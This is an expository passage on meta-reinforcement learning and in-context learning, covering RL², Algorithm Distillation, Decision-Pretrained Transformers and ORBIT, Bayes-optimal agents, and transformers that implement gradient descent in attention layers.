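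In another simulation, the network received the reward prediction error as an input instead of the reward. Wang and Kurth-Nelson raised or lowered this input artificially, imitating experiments in which researchers stimulate or block dopamine in rats. The network's later choices changed as the rats' had, although its weights stayed fixed. This is stronger evidence than the network's improvement alone, because it shows that changing a signal inside the memory loop changes what the agent does later.

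Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee a good inner learner in every run. All 50 networks trained on the picture task met them, but only 14 reached the best possible performance. The others may have learned part of the task. Wang and Kurth-Nelson add that, besides being recurrent, the network must be able to hold information for long enough. Participants in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also disagree over whether the result is a separate learning algorithm or a network conditioning on its observations, and one accepts both descriptions.

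Experimenters have since looked for such a system in animals. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) as further evidence for the theory. The orbitofrontal cortex is part of the prefrontal cortex.

### The two-step task

The best-known simulation uses a task that neuroscientists designed to separate model-free learning from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of where actions lead. In the 2016 version, the agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to room A 75% of the time and otherwise to room B, and the second usually leads to room B. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent isn't told which is which.

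Suppose the agent takes the first action, happens to land in room B and gets a payout. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the first action, because a reward followed it. But the payout makes B nine times as likely as the other room to be the good one, and the second action is more likely to lead there. The second action now has a 66% chance of a payout and the first only 34%, so a model-based learner switches to the second.

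The outer loop in these experiments is model-free, but the trained network switched, as a model-based learner would. In the 2018 version, the payout probabilities also changed from time to time, and the network with frozen weights again behaved like a model-based learner. Its reward prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and hardly matched those of a model-free one.

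The network could make these choices without planning. In 2016 Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model-free system can produce the same choices if it represents its situation suitably, and they suspected that their own network worked this way. The later paper adds a finer analysis of how the last five trials affect the next choice. Wang and Kurth-Nelson say that the pattern found in rats rules out one model-free explanation, and the network produced a pattern of the same kind. But the network could still be doing something even simpler. The routes to the two rooms never changed in the 2016 version, so the outer loop could store them in the weights as a rule for counting results. A payout in B or no payout in A would count towards the second action, and the opposite results would count towards the first. With payouts that change over time, older results would also have to count for less.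 A network that kept such a tally would make model-based choices without looking ahead, and only an examination of its internal computations could distinguish it from a network that plans.

### Three other outer objectives

RL² learns by acting and collecting rewards. Later agents also learn in memory while their weights stay fixed, but some are trained on a very different outer objective, which affects how they use the same experience.

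Algorithm Distillation uses the loss given earlier to train a transformer to predict the actions in recordings of another algorithm's learning. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer carries no hidden state forward, so it rereads as much of the history as fits in its input. That input has to cover several episodes, because a shorter stretch would show how the original algorithm behaved at one stage of its learning but not how it was improving.

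One test environment, Dark Room, shows why the agent needs this longer memory. The agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid, observes only its own position, and has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal. It can reach at most 20 new squares per episode, so a full search takes at least four episodes, and the agent has to remember where it has already looked. Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that the transformer learned from the history in its input on tasks like this and on a maze it observed through images.

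The main control, Expert Distillation, used the same kind of transformer but trained it on recordings of experts that had already finished learning. It did poorly on a problem with ten slot machines, while Algorithm Distillation and RL² both learned. Algorithm Distillation also did better than RL² when the good machines were in unfamiliar places. Expert Distillation's poor result suggests that the transformer needs examples of improvement to learn how to improve. It doesn't rule out that the model only recognizes which task it is in when it plays Dark Room, where there are only 81 possible goals and finding the goal identifies the task. A related environment with an invisible key and an invisible door has 6,561 combinations. A model is less likely to have a separate solution for each of these, but it could still look for the key and the door one at a time.

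Decision-Pretrained Transformers, which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learn from correct answers. The training program gives the model a set of past interactions $D$ from a task and a state $s$, and scores its prediction of the best action $a^*$ there:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\varphi(a^* \mid s, D)\big]$$

Designers therefore need to know the best action for every training task, but not for the test tasks. The main result was that such a model explored when it acted in a new task, even though its loss included no reward and nobody had trained it to explore. To show that the model learns from $D$, researchers have to test it on new tasks where the best action can't be known in advance, and check that its choices improve as $D$ grows. Without this test, good choices could come from memorizing which actions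 are usually best.

The two slot machines from earlier show how these objectives differ. One machine pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. A first pull on the left machine has just paid out, so it has a 75% chance of being the better one. An RL² agent that had fully optimized its objective would pull left again, for an average payout of 0.625. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer that had fully optimized its objective would predict "left" with probability 0.75, because that minimizes its loss. If it picks actions according to its predictions, it still pulls right a quarter of the time and averages about 0.56. An Algorithm Distillation model trained on the upper-confidence-bound rule would pull right, for an average of 0.375, because that rule tries every machine once before comparing them. All three would be learning in memory and behaving as their outer objectives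 train them to.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, returned to reinforcement learning but greatly enlarged the set of tasks. The 2023 paper *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a transformer-based agent in a simulated three-dimensional world where the layout, the rules and the goal all vary. Its outer objective has the same form as that of RL²,

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim q(M)}\Big[\sum_{e=1}^{k} G_e(M)\Big]$$

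where $G_e$ is the return in attempt $e$, $k$ is the number of attempts at one task, and discounting is left out for simplicity. The distribution $q$ changes during training, because the program favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. AdA's main result was that it adapted to new tasks over a few attempts about as quickly as human players.

The relevant evidence of learning within a task is improvement from the first attempt to later ones at the same task with fixed weights. A high score on the first attempt is not evidence of this, because an agent with this much practice could do well on a new task just from good general skills, such as finding its way around and trying out objects.

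### Language models trained across episodes

Language models have since made it possible to start from a system that already knows a great deal. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, presented ORBIT, which applies the idea behind RL² to Qwen3, a family of language models with publicly available weights. The model plays the same game three times, and the full record of the earlier episodes stays in its input. The outer loop maximizes the average number of wins,

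$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{e=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[\text{the model wins episode } e]\Big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting, so a win in the third episode is worth as much as one in the first. A model that gives up the first episode to gather information and then wins twice scores higher than one that wins only the first.

For each game, the training program records four attempts of three episodes each and compares the number of wins in each attempt with the average. If the attempts produce 0, 1, 1 and 2 wins, the program makes the actions in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely. The other two attempts have no effect because they match the average of 1. The training games were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack. Lin and colleagues tested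 the model on two games left out of this training: a maze where it sees only the four neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, where it has to find a hidden code.

They compared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model: the original, one trained with reinforcement learning on the same games but rewarded for single episodes, and one trained with ORBIT. The last column gives the average number of new states the model visited in the second episode after failing the first.

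| Version of Qwen3-8B | Maze, wins in episode 3 | Mastermind, wins in episode 3 | New states after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 27% | 1.64 |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% | 4.11 |
| Trained with ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 |

ORBIT's success rate rose from each episode to the next in both games, while its weights stayed the same. The version trained on single episodes had practised the same games, so practice alone doesn't explain ORBIT's advantage over it. That version did worse than the original model in Mastermind, but in the maze it improved more than two thirds as much as ORBIT and explored almost as much after a failure. Training across episodes therefore mattered much more in Mastermind than in the maze.

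In Mastermind, the code has three different digits from 1 to 6, which gives 120 possibilities, and the model has three guesses per episode. If it uses the feedback from all three episodes, it effectively has nine guesses. Qwen3 had very likely read about Mastermind in its original training, so it may well have recognized the game and known good strategies for it, but it still had to work out the code from its input. Some of the third-episode wins may have been easy, because a model that found the code in an earlier episode only had to repeat it, which is a simple kind of learning from the record.

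Lin and colleagues also show a maze in which the ORBIT model failed twice, wrote a short summary of what had gone wrong, and then took a new route to the goal. They say this behaviour emerged without an explicit instruction to reflect. However, their prompt tells the model to use information from earlier episodes to succeed faster, so the model didn't have to discover that they were relevant. An RL² agent receives only numbers or images, so it gets no such hint.

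Larger versions of Qwen3 gained more from ORBIT, mainly in the second and third episodes. Lin and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on the two test games. That comparison probably favors ORBIT somewhat, because in their study of larger models they reported whichever version from the first 100 training steps did best in the third episode of the test games. First-episode success barely rose with size and could even fall for the largest model. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models use the first episode to gather information, which the outer objective would reward.

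The models' inputs could hold at most 32,768 *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model reads, so each game had only three episodes. The training program gave no reward for attempts that ran over the limit.

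## Meta-trained agents as approximate Bayesian learners

Nobody writes the rules by which agents such as RL² learn, but we can work out what those rules would be if the outer loop optimized perfectly. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the ideal learner behaves like a Bayesian one. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible task, its *prior*. After each observation, it raises the probability of the tasks that made that observation likely, and the updated probabilities are its *posterior*. For a meta-trained system, the prior is the meta-training distribution, called the *task prior* in this role.

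### Why the log-loss leads to Bayesian prediction

The argument is easiest for a network that only predicts. In every episode, the program draws a hidden task $z$ with probability $P(z)$, and the task generates a sequence $x = x_1, x_2, \dots$ Before each element, the network outputs a probability for every possible next element. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the element that came. Over a whole sequence these losses add up to $-\log \pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the product of those probabilities. The outer objective is therefore

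$$-\sum_z P(z)\sum_x P(x\mid z)\log\pi(x) \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x)$$

with $P(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid z)$, the probability of the sequence averaged over all tasks. The hidden task drops out because neither the network's output nor the loss depends on it directly. The right-hand side splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) \;+\; \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

The network cannot change the first part. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = P$. A network that minimizes the outer objective must therefore give every sequence its average probability $P(x)$. Dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of a shorter one gives the prediction for the next element:

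$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_z P(z\mid x_{<t})\;P(x_t\mid z, x_{<t})$$

The ideal predictor outputs the *posterior predictive distribution*, which averages the predictions for each task, weighted by how probable that task is given the elements seen so far. The weights change as the sequence goes on, so the predictor adapts to the task.

Informally, among all training sequences that begin the same way, the next element follows the distribution that Bayes' rule would give, because likelier tasks contribute more of the sequences. A network that learns these frequencies therefore makes the same predictions without calculating a posterior. Ortega and colleagues call the update *amortized*, meaning that the computation is done in advance, during training.

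### Three heads in four flips

Suppose each task is a coin, and the program draws its probability of heads, $p$, uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has seen three heads and one tail. Averaged over all coins, a particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails has the probability

$$\int_0^1 p^h(1-p)^t\,dp = \frac{h!\,t!}{(h+t+1)!}$$

For three heads and a tail this is 1/20, and for the same sequence followed by another head it is 1/30. The ideal prediction for heads is the second number divided by the first, 2/3. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, it is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$.

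The observed frequency of heads is 3/4, but even a fair coin gives three heads in four flips a quarter of the time, so a history like this one often comes from a coin whose probability of heads is closer to 1/2. A network that predicted 3/4 after such histories would have an average loss of 0.654 on the next flip, compared with 0.637 for one that predicted 2/3. The outer loop therefore pushes the prediction towards 2/3.

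The formula uses only two counts, so the learner can forget the order of the flips. Ten flips can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 pairs of counts. The counts are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that they keep everything relevant to the prediction. Ortega and colleagues drew the ideal predictor as a grid of states, one for each pair of counts, in which each flip moves the predictor to a neighbouring state. They then trained a recurrent network with 20 memory units on sequences of ten flips and plotted its hidden state along the two directions in which it varied most. The plot closely resembled the grid.

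However, the log-loss does not require the memory to be this minimal. A network could represent heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads as different internal states without increasing its loss, as long as it made the same prediction after both. Ortega and colleagues note that trained networks often store more information than the minimum, and that different starting weights can lead to different internal states.

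### The best policy for a distribution of tasks

For an agent that acts, the outer objective is the average return over tasks. Write $h_t$ for the history of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$, and $o_t$ for the outcome of that step, including the reward. The probability that the program draws task $z$ and that a given history then occurs is

$$P(z)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;P(o_t\mid z, h_t, a_t)$$

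The agent sees only the history, so the factors $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ are the same for every task. They cancel when one compares how probable the tasks are given the history. The posterior therefore depends on how the environment responded and not on why the agent chose its actions. The expected reward of the next action is an average over tasks with these posterior weights. If $k$ steps remain, the most an agent can expect is

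$$V_k(h)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+V_{k-1}(h')\;\big|\;h,a\,\big],\qquad V_0=0$$

where $h'$ is the history with the new action and its outcome added. (With discounting, a factor $\gamma$ goes in front of $V_{k-1}$.) One solves this backwards. At the last step the best action is simply the one with the highest expected reward. Once the last step has a value for every history, the step before it can take those values into account, and so on back to the beginning. No policy that depends on the history alone can do better after any history, so the policy that always picks the maximizing action has the highest average return. That policy is the *Bayes-optimal agent* for the task prior, and it is also what an outer loop like RL²'s would find if it optimized perfectly.

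A slot machine with two arms illustrates what this means for exploration. One arm pays out with probability 0.55 in every task. For the other arm, the program draws a new payout probability for each task, uniformly between 0 and 1. Each payout is worth 1.

With a single pull, the agent should take the familiar arm, because the unknown one pays only 0.5 on average. With two pulls, staying with the familiar arm earns 1.10. If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it earns 0.5 on average from that pull. Half the time the pull pays out, which raises the arm's expected payout to 2/3, so the agent pulls it again. Otherwise the expected payout falls to 1/3 and the agent goes back to 0.55. The total is

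$$0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108$$

Exploring now wins by a small margin, which grows with three pulls, where the values are 1.725 for exploring and 1.65 for not exploring. Designers of reinforcement learning algorithms often add a bonus to the reward for trying unfamiliar actions. This agent gets no bonus and explores only because it can react to what it finds.

### Thompson sampling uses the same beliefs differently

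Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train an agent to use Thompson sampling, which draws one task at random from the posterior and takes the action that would be best in that task. The method requires an expert for each training task, meaning a policy that has access to the task's identity. The agent acts and is trained with log-loss to predict what the expert would have done. By the same argument as for sequences, the loss is lowest when the agent's action probabilities equal the posterior-weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

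The agent has to collect the training histories itself, and the expert only provides the correct answers. If the expert chose the actions, they would reveal the task, and the network would learn to infer the task from them. When the network later acted alone, it would make the same inference from its own actions, and might rate an arm as good because it had happened to pull it.

In the two-arm example, the expert pulls the unknown arm whenever its payout probability is above 0.55, which is true of 45% of tasks. The trained agent's first pull therefore goes to the unknown arm with probability 0.45, however many pulls are left. The average totals are:

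| Policy | One pull | Two pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Always the familiar arm | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.528 | 1.074 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.55 | 1.108 |

Over two pulls, Thompson sampling does worse than never exploring. It explores when there is no time left to use the result, and it sometimes pulls the unknown arm again after that arm gave no reward. Ortega and colleagues call such an agent optimal for the log-loss but not Bayes-optimal. It updates its beliefs in the same way as a Bayes-optimal agent, so knowing that a trained agent is Bayesian is not enough to predict how it will act. That also depends on the outer objective. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns from correct actions, and this kind of objective leads to Thompson sampling.

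### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

All of this describes a perfect outer loop. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close real training comes, using 14 families of tasks simple enough to solve exactly. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a sequence of coin flips, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential or Gaussian distributions, with several priors for most kinds. The other four were two-armed slot machines, with payouts that were either 0 or 1 in some families and drawn from a Gaussian distribution in others. Every episode lasted 20 steps. For each family, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks from different starting weights.

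For the prediction tasks, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and the Bayes-optimal ones at each step. Several policies can be equally good on slot machines, so there they compared the rewards that the network and the Bayes-optimal player earned. On both measures, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal solutions. In the examples shown, the match continued up to step 30, ten steps past the end of the longest training episode.

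The slot-machine comparison is the less strict of the two. Two players can earn nearly the same reward while often choosing different arms, especially when the arms are almost equally good. The reference player also used Gittins indices, which do not guarantee the best play in episodes that end after 20 pulls.

Memory was essential. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the last few steps, performance dropped sharply. In some families, a window as long as the episode almost completely restored it, but in others performance levelled off below the recurrent network's.

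Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks during training. Early on, the ten networks for a task behaved rather differently from one another, and they learned some parts of the episode before others. Later all ten moved towards the Bayes-optimal behaviour and stayed there. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is a *fixed point* of training, a solution that further training leaves unchanged. The theory already implies this, since no change of weights can improve on the best possible score. The experiment showed that ordinary training could also reach this solution from ten different starting points.

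### Whether the memories match as well

Two systems can produce the same outputs from different internal states. To compare the states, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. They treat each agent as a machine that takes an input, moves to a new internal state and produces an output. Machine A *simulates* machine B if one can translate every state of B into a state of A such that two conditions hold:

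- When both machines receive the same input, their new states are again translations of each other.
- They produce the same output.

For the coin, the translation would turn each hidden state of the network into a count of heads and a count of tails. The Bayesian counter would simulate the network if seeing another head always moved the network to a state whose translation had one more head, and if the network and the counter made the same predictions.

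Real hidden states are lists of 64 or 512 numbers, so the test can only be approximate. Mikulik and colleagues reduced the lists to the two to four directions in which they varied most, using as many directions as the exact solution has dimensions. After training, these directions accounted for between 88% and 97% of the variation. They then trained a small separate network for the translation and measured the errors in states and outputs on 500 new episodes.

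The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well. The reverse was less reliable: when the researchers translated a Bayesian state into a hidden state, the network's output was sometimes clearly wrong. They think this is because the networks store more than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the Bayesian agent the same counts but may leave the network in two different states. Translating into the Bayesian state can merge those two states, but translating back can produce only one of them. The method may also have contributed, because it set the directions of the hidden state that the translation didn't cover to their average values, discarding anything the network stored there.

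In the slot-machine tasks, a network's hidden states translated well into the Bayesian agent's states even before training, often about as well as after it. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own hidden state, so a translator can recover the counts from it. The good results in this direction are therefore weaker evidence. If a translator can find the counts in an untrained network, the Bayesian agent will almost automatically simulate a trained network that behaves like it. Translating the Bayesian agent's states into the network's is more informative about what training did to the memory, but the agreement was weaker in that direction.

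In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of tasks. In one task, an agent must open one of two doors, where one hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that brings a penalty of 100. Before choosing, the agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1. They compared ordinary RL² with an agent whose memory also had to predict upcoming observations and rewards. The predicting agent's memory was consistently closer to the Bayesian states, even when both agents had found the best policy. On difficult tasks where an agent has to seek out information, only the predicting agent found the best policy. Meta-trained agents therefore cannot be relied on to converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour outside simple tasks, even when the network could in principle represent the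 solution.

*Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) uses a different method and reports that estimates based on such agents' memories are overconfident. An agent can evidently choose well even if its memory lacks an accurate measure of its uncertainty.

### Where the idealization breaks down

The proof assumes that the network can represent the best learner and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Predicting coin flips requires only counts of heads and tails, but in a task where every detail of the history matters, the number of histories that call for different responses can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. A network of fixed size then has to lose some of that detail. It also has to extrapolate to situations that never occurred in training, such as those in longer episodes.

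The task distribution in the theory also differs from the tasks in the training data. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) restates the result of Ortega and colleagues with this distinction. The posterior predictive distribution minimizes the average loss over the whole process that generates tasks, whereas training minimizes the loss on a finite sample from it. If the sample is a thousand coins with biases drawn from the uniform distribution, a perfect learner for that sample would treat those thousand as the only possible coins.

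### The tasks in training and the distribution behind them

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) shows which of these two priors a transformer ends up with. Each task was a list of eight numbers, $w$. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each an input $x$ of eight numbers with a target $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise, and predicted each target from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian distribution and trained only on those, with new examples every time. The number of tasks ranged from very few to about a million.

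If the prior contains only the training tasks, the best prediction uses a weighted average of the stored $w$'s, with weights that shrink exponentially as a task's squared errors on the examples add up. If the prior is the full Gaussian distribution, the best method is *ridge regression*, a standard way of fitting a line that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. The two methods differ greatly on new tasks. Suppose, in one dimension, that the training slopes are 1 and 3, the true slope is 2.4, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. After one example at $x=1$ with target 2.4, the stored-task method estimates a slope of 2.92. After ten such examples it estimates 3.00, because nearly all the weight has moved to the incorrect slope of 3. Ridge regression estimates 1.92 after one example and 2.34 after ten.

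With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the stored-task method, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. There was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks generally moved the transformer towards the stored-task method, while above it, more training moved the transformer towards ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as any method could. The stored-task method would still have had a lower loss on the training tasks, so the transformer was not fully minimizing its outer objective.

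Raventós and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. One was that the transformer had not trained for long enough, but training a smaller transformer, which had a lower threshold, for four times as long did not change its threshold. The other was that the transformer had stored all the tasks, but imprecisely. They modelled this by blurring each stored task into a cloud, with the width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat the blurred version. The threshold rose when they made the small transformer larger. It also rose when they made the tasks more complex, though only roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold.

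The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title is relative to the training tasks. The transformer behaved like a Bayesian with the Gaussian prior, which the researchers had in mind but which was not the prior in the training data. This deviation happened to be useful, but someone looking at the outer objective alone would not have predicted it, because limited capacity and training dynamics also affect which learner emerges.

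### Results since 2025

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of learner in regression, classification, and guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. They explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Storing every task gives a lower training loss but is more complex, and the complexity grows with the number of tasks. Training favours the simpler strategy at first, then gradually gives more weight to the loss. A formula based on this idea, with three fitted numbers, predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without access to their weights.

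Their account also covers the observation that a transformer trained on a moderate number of tasks may first learn the general method and later, with more training, go back to relying on the stored tasks. The time until this reversal grows faster than the number of tasks, so the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found could partly reflect a long delay, although their small transformer showed no sign of reverting. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar crossover between idealized predictors. Identifying a known task works better with few tasks and short sequences, while estimating the statistics directly works better with many tasks and long sequences.

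When test tasks come from the training distribution and training is extensive, transformers come close to the exact Bayesian predictor. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a remaining gap below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), transformers solved regression problems using a description of the task. In the worst case, a description was equivalent to 14.3 worked examples for the transformer and 16.1 for the exact solution. Transformers trained with descriptions that were right 90% of the time kept treating them as about 90% reliable even when every description was right, as one would expect if the prior is stored in the weights.

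An agent can score well and still depart from Bayesian reasoning. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Decision-Pretrained Transformers on slot machines for two properties that follow from Bayes' rule. First, only the sufficient statistic should matter, so shuffling the record of past pulls should leave the action probabilities unchanged. Second, a learner should not expect its beliefs to rise or fall on average. For example, after three heads and a tail, the ideal predictor of coin flips gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2/3.

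To test for drift, a model has to simulate its own future, including rewards, which the original transformers do not predict. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that do. All three models failed the sufficient-statistic test in every setting, and the two variants also failed the drift test, even when their choices earned about as much as Thompson sampling. Forcing the models to ignore the order of the record did not remove the violations. Because these statistical tests can detect small but systematic deviations, a model that fails them may still be a good approximation. The failures do mean that matching Thompson sampling's performance does not prove that a model performs the same computation. *Position* (2026), which argues for building AI systems that combine evidence by Bayes' rule, notes that earlier tests on large language models found violations of the same kind. *Learning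 Source Structure* (2026) takes a sensible approach to the theory by treating the exact Bayesian predictor as a standard to measure a network against, without assuming that the network matches it.

### Learners from a single stream of data

Ortega and colleagues also argue that meta-learning can arise even when nobody sets up a collection of tasks. Suppose a network with finitely many memory states predicts one endless stream of data, and a training algorithm keeps adjusting its weights using a long stretch of the past. At least one memory state must keep recurring. Cutting the stream at each recurrence gives pieces that all start from the same memory state, as episodes do in deliberate meta-training. The source of the data may be in a different condition at the start of each piece, and this condition acts as the hidden task, so the network in effect trains on many tasks.

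They warn that people would have little control over what such a network learned to learn, which they treat as an open problem in AI safety. But their argument shows only that the form is the same, and they report no experiment. Whether learning within a piece lowers the loss depends on the data. For example, a stream that always alternates between 0 and 1 contains nothing a network would need to learn anew each time.

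### A Bayes-optimal action without a search

A network can always take the Bayes-optimal action without working out which action is best, as the two-pull example shows. The optimal policy is to pull the unknown arm, then pull it again after a payout or switch to the familiar arm after a blank. A network with these responses stored in its weights earns 1.108 on average, the most any agent can, without ever comparing 1.108 with 1.10. The outer loop in effect made that comparison by reinforcing the choices that earned more.

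The same explanation could apply to the slot machines of Mikulik and colleagues. With two arms that pay 0 or 1, there are about 275 billion possible histories before the twentieth pull. But only the number of 0s and 1s from each arm matters, and these counts can form only 8,855 combinations over the whole episode. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights could plausibly approximate a table of that size. Their own Bayes-optimal player did something similar, pulling the arm with the higher Gittins index after the program had calculated the indices in advance.

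The simulation test also could not have detected a search, because it compares what the two systems remember between steps and what they output, not the calculation within a step. A network that looked ahead through all possible futures before each pull would pass, and so would one that looked up the answer in a stored table, provided that both kept the same counts.

In richer environments the table would be too large for any network, and the exact solution is usually infeasible to calculate. A network might then score well with fewer resources by looking ahead at run time, as in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, where run-time optimization is worthwhile once there are enough different tasks. But a network without room for the table could also use rules of thumb. The Bayesian result doesn't show which is more likely, because it concerns only the behaviour that would score best.

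Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a meta-trained agent can therefore be Bayes-optimal on its training tasks without being a mesa-optimizer. If it only looks up responses in a table, its behavioural objective is expected return under the task prior, but it has no mesa-objective. The difference could matter on an unfamiliar task. Suppose the network also receives the number of remaining pulls as input but has trained only on two-pull episodes. If a test episode allows one pull, an agent that correctly calculates expected return would take the familiar arm, while one that had only memorized the best opening move would still try the unknown arm.

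## Which algorithms are found inside trained learners

Researchers have to examine a trained network's weights and activations to find out whether it searches or looks up stored responses. They sometimes start by working out weights that would make a network run a given algorithm. This proves only that such a network could run it, so they then compare those weights with trained ones, look for the algorithm's intermediate results in the activations, or change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Most of this work uses small transformers and simple numerical tasks, because larger networks are hard to interpret.

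### A gradient step in one attention layer

A transformer processes a list of vectors called tokens, and its *attention* layers move information between them. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by every token's key to measure how well they match, then adds up the values, weighted by the matches. Standard transformers first use a function called *softmax* to turn the matches into positive weights that sum to 1. *Linear* attention skips this step.

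Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the network has to predict the $y$ that belongs to $x = 3$. An ordinary program could fit $y = wx$ by lowering the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

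At a starting weight of 0, the slope of this loss is $-(1\times 2 + 2\times 3) = -8$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.8, and the prediction for 3 is 2.4.

The attention layer gets the same answer without calculating the weight. Let each example's key be its $x$ and its value be its $y$, and let the query be 3. The matches are $1\times 3 = 3$ and $2\times 3 = 6$, and the weighted sum of the values is $2\times 3 + 3\times 6 = 24$. A factor of 0.1, stored in the layer's weights, turns this into 2.4. The two calculations agree because they differ only in the order of multiplication:

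$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x_{\text{query}} \;=\; \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_{\text{query}})$$

(The 2022 paper averages the loss over the examples, so its step size would have to be 0.2 here.)

The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 1.6 and predicts 4.8, so one step gets halfway to that value. Later layers can take more steps because each layer also subtracts the current fit from the examples' targets. After the first layer, the targets are $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$ and $3 - 1.6 = 1.4$. The second layer adds $0.1\times(1.2\times 3 + 1.4\times 6) = 1.2$ to the prediction, bringing it to 3.6, the same as after a second step of gradient descent.

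### Comparing trained weights with the construction

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten input variables and ten examples each, drawing new tasks at every update. The trained layer's predictions, and the rate at which they changed with the input, almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step with a step size tuned on 10,000 tasks.

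A different algorithm could still give the same predictions, so they also compared the weights. The layer's output depends only on two products of weight matrices, and one product can grow by any factor if the other shrinks by the same factor. After correcting for this, they found that the trained products looked like the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two sets had the same loss as either. On larger inputs than in training, the layer got worse exactly as gradient descent did. They also applied the layer repeatedly, which it wasn't trained to do. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged when each update was applied at full strength, but with updates scaled to 75%, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

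This is about as good as evidence for an inner algorithm gets, but it weakens in larger networks. Two layers with shared weights did better than two steps of gradient descent. They matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the example inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a learned number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most, which evens out the curvature of the loss. In a network trained on tasks with 25 examples, $\gamma$ was about 0.1. That changes a curvature of 5 to about 1.3 and a curvature of 1 to about 0.8, so a single learning rate suits both directions much better. With five separate layers, a version of GD++ with ten tuned numbers still reproduced the predictions closely, but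 mixing its weights with the trained ones now raised the loss, so the evidence that these networks implement GD++ is again mainly behavioural.

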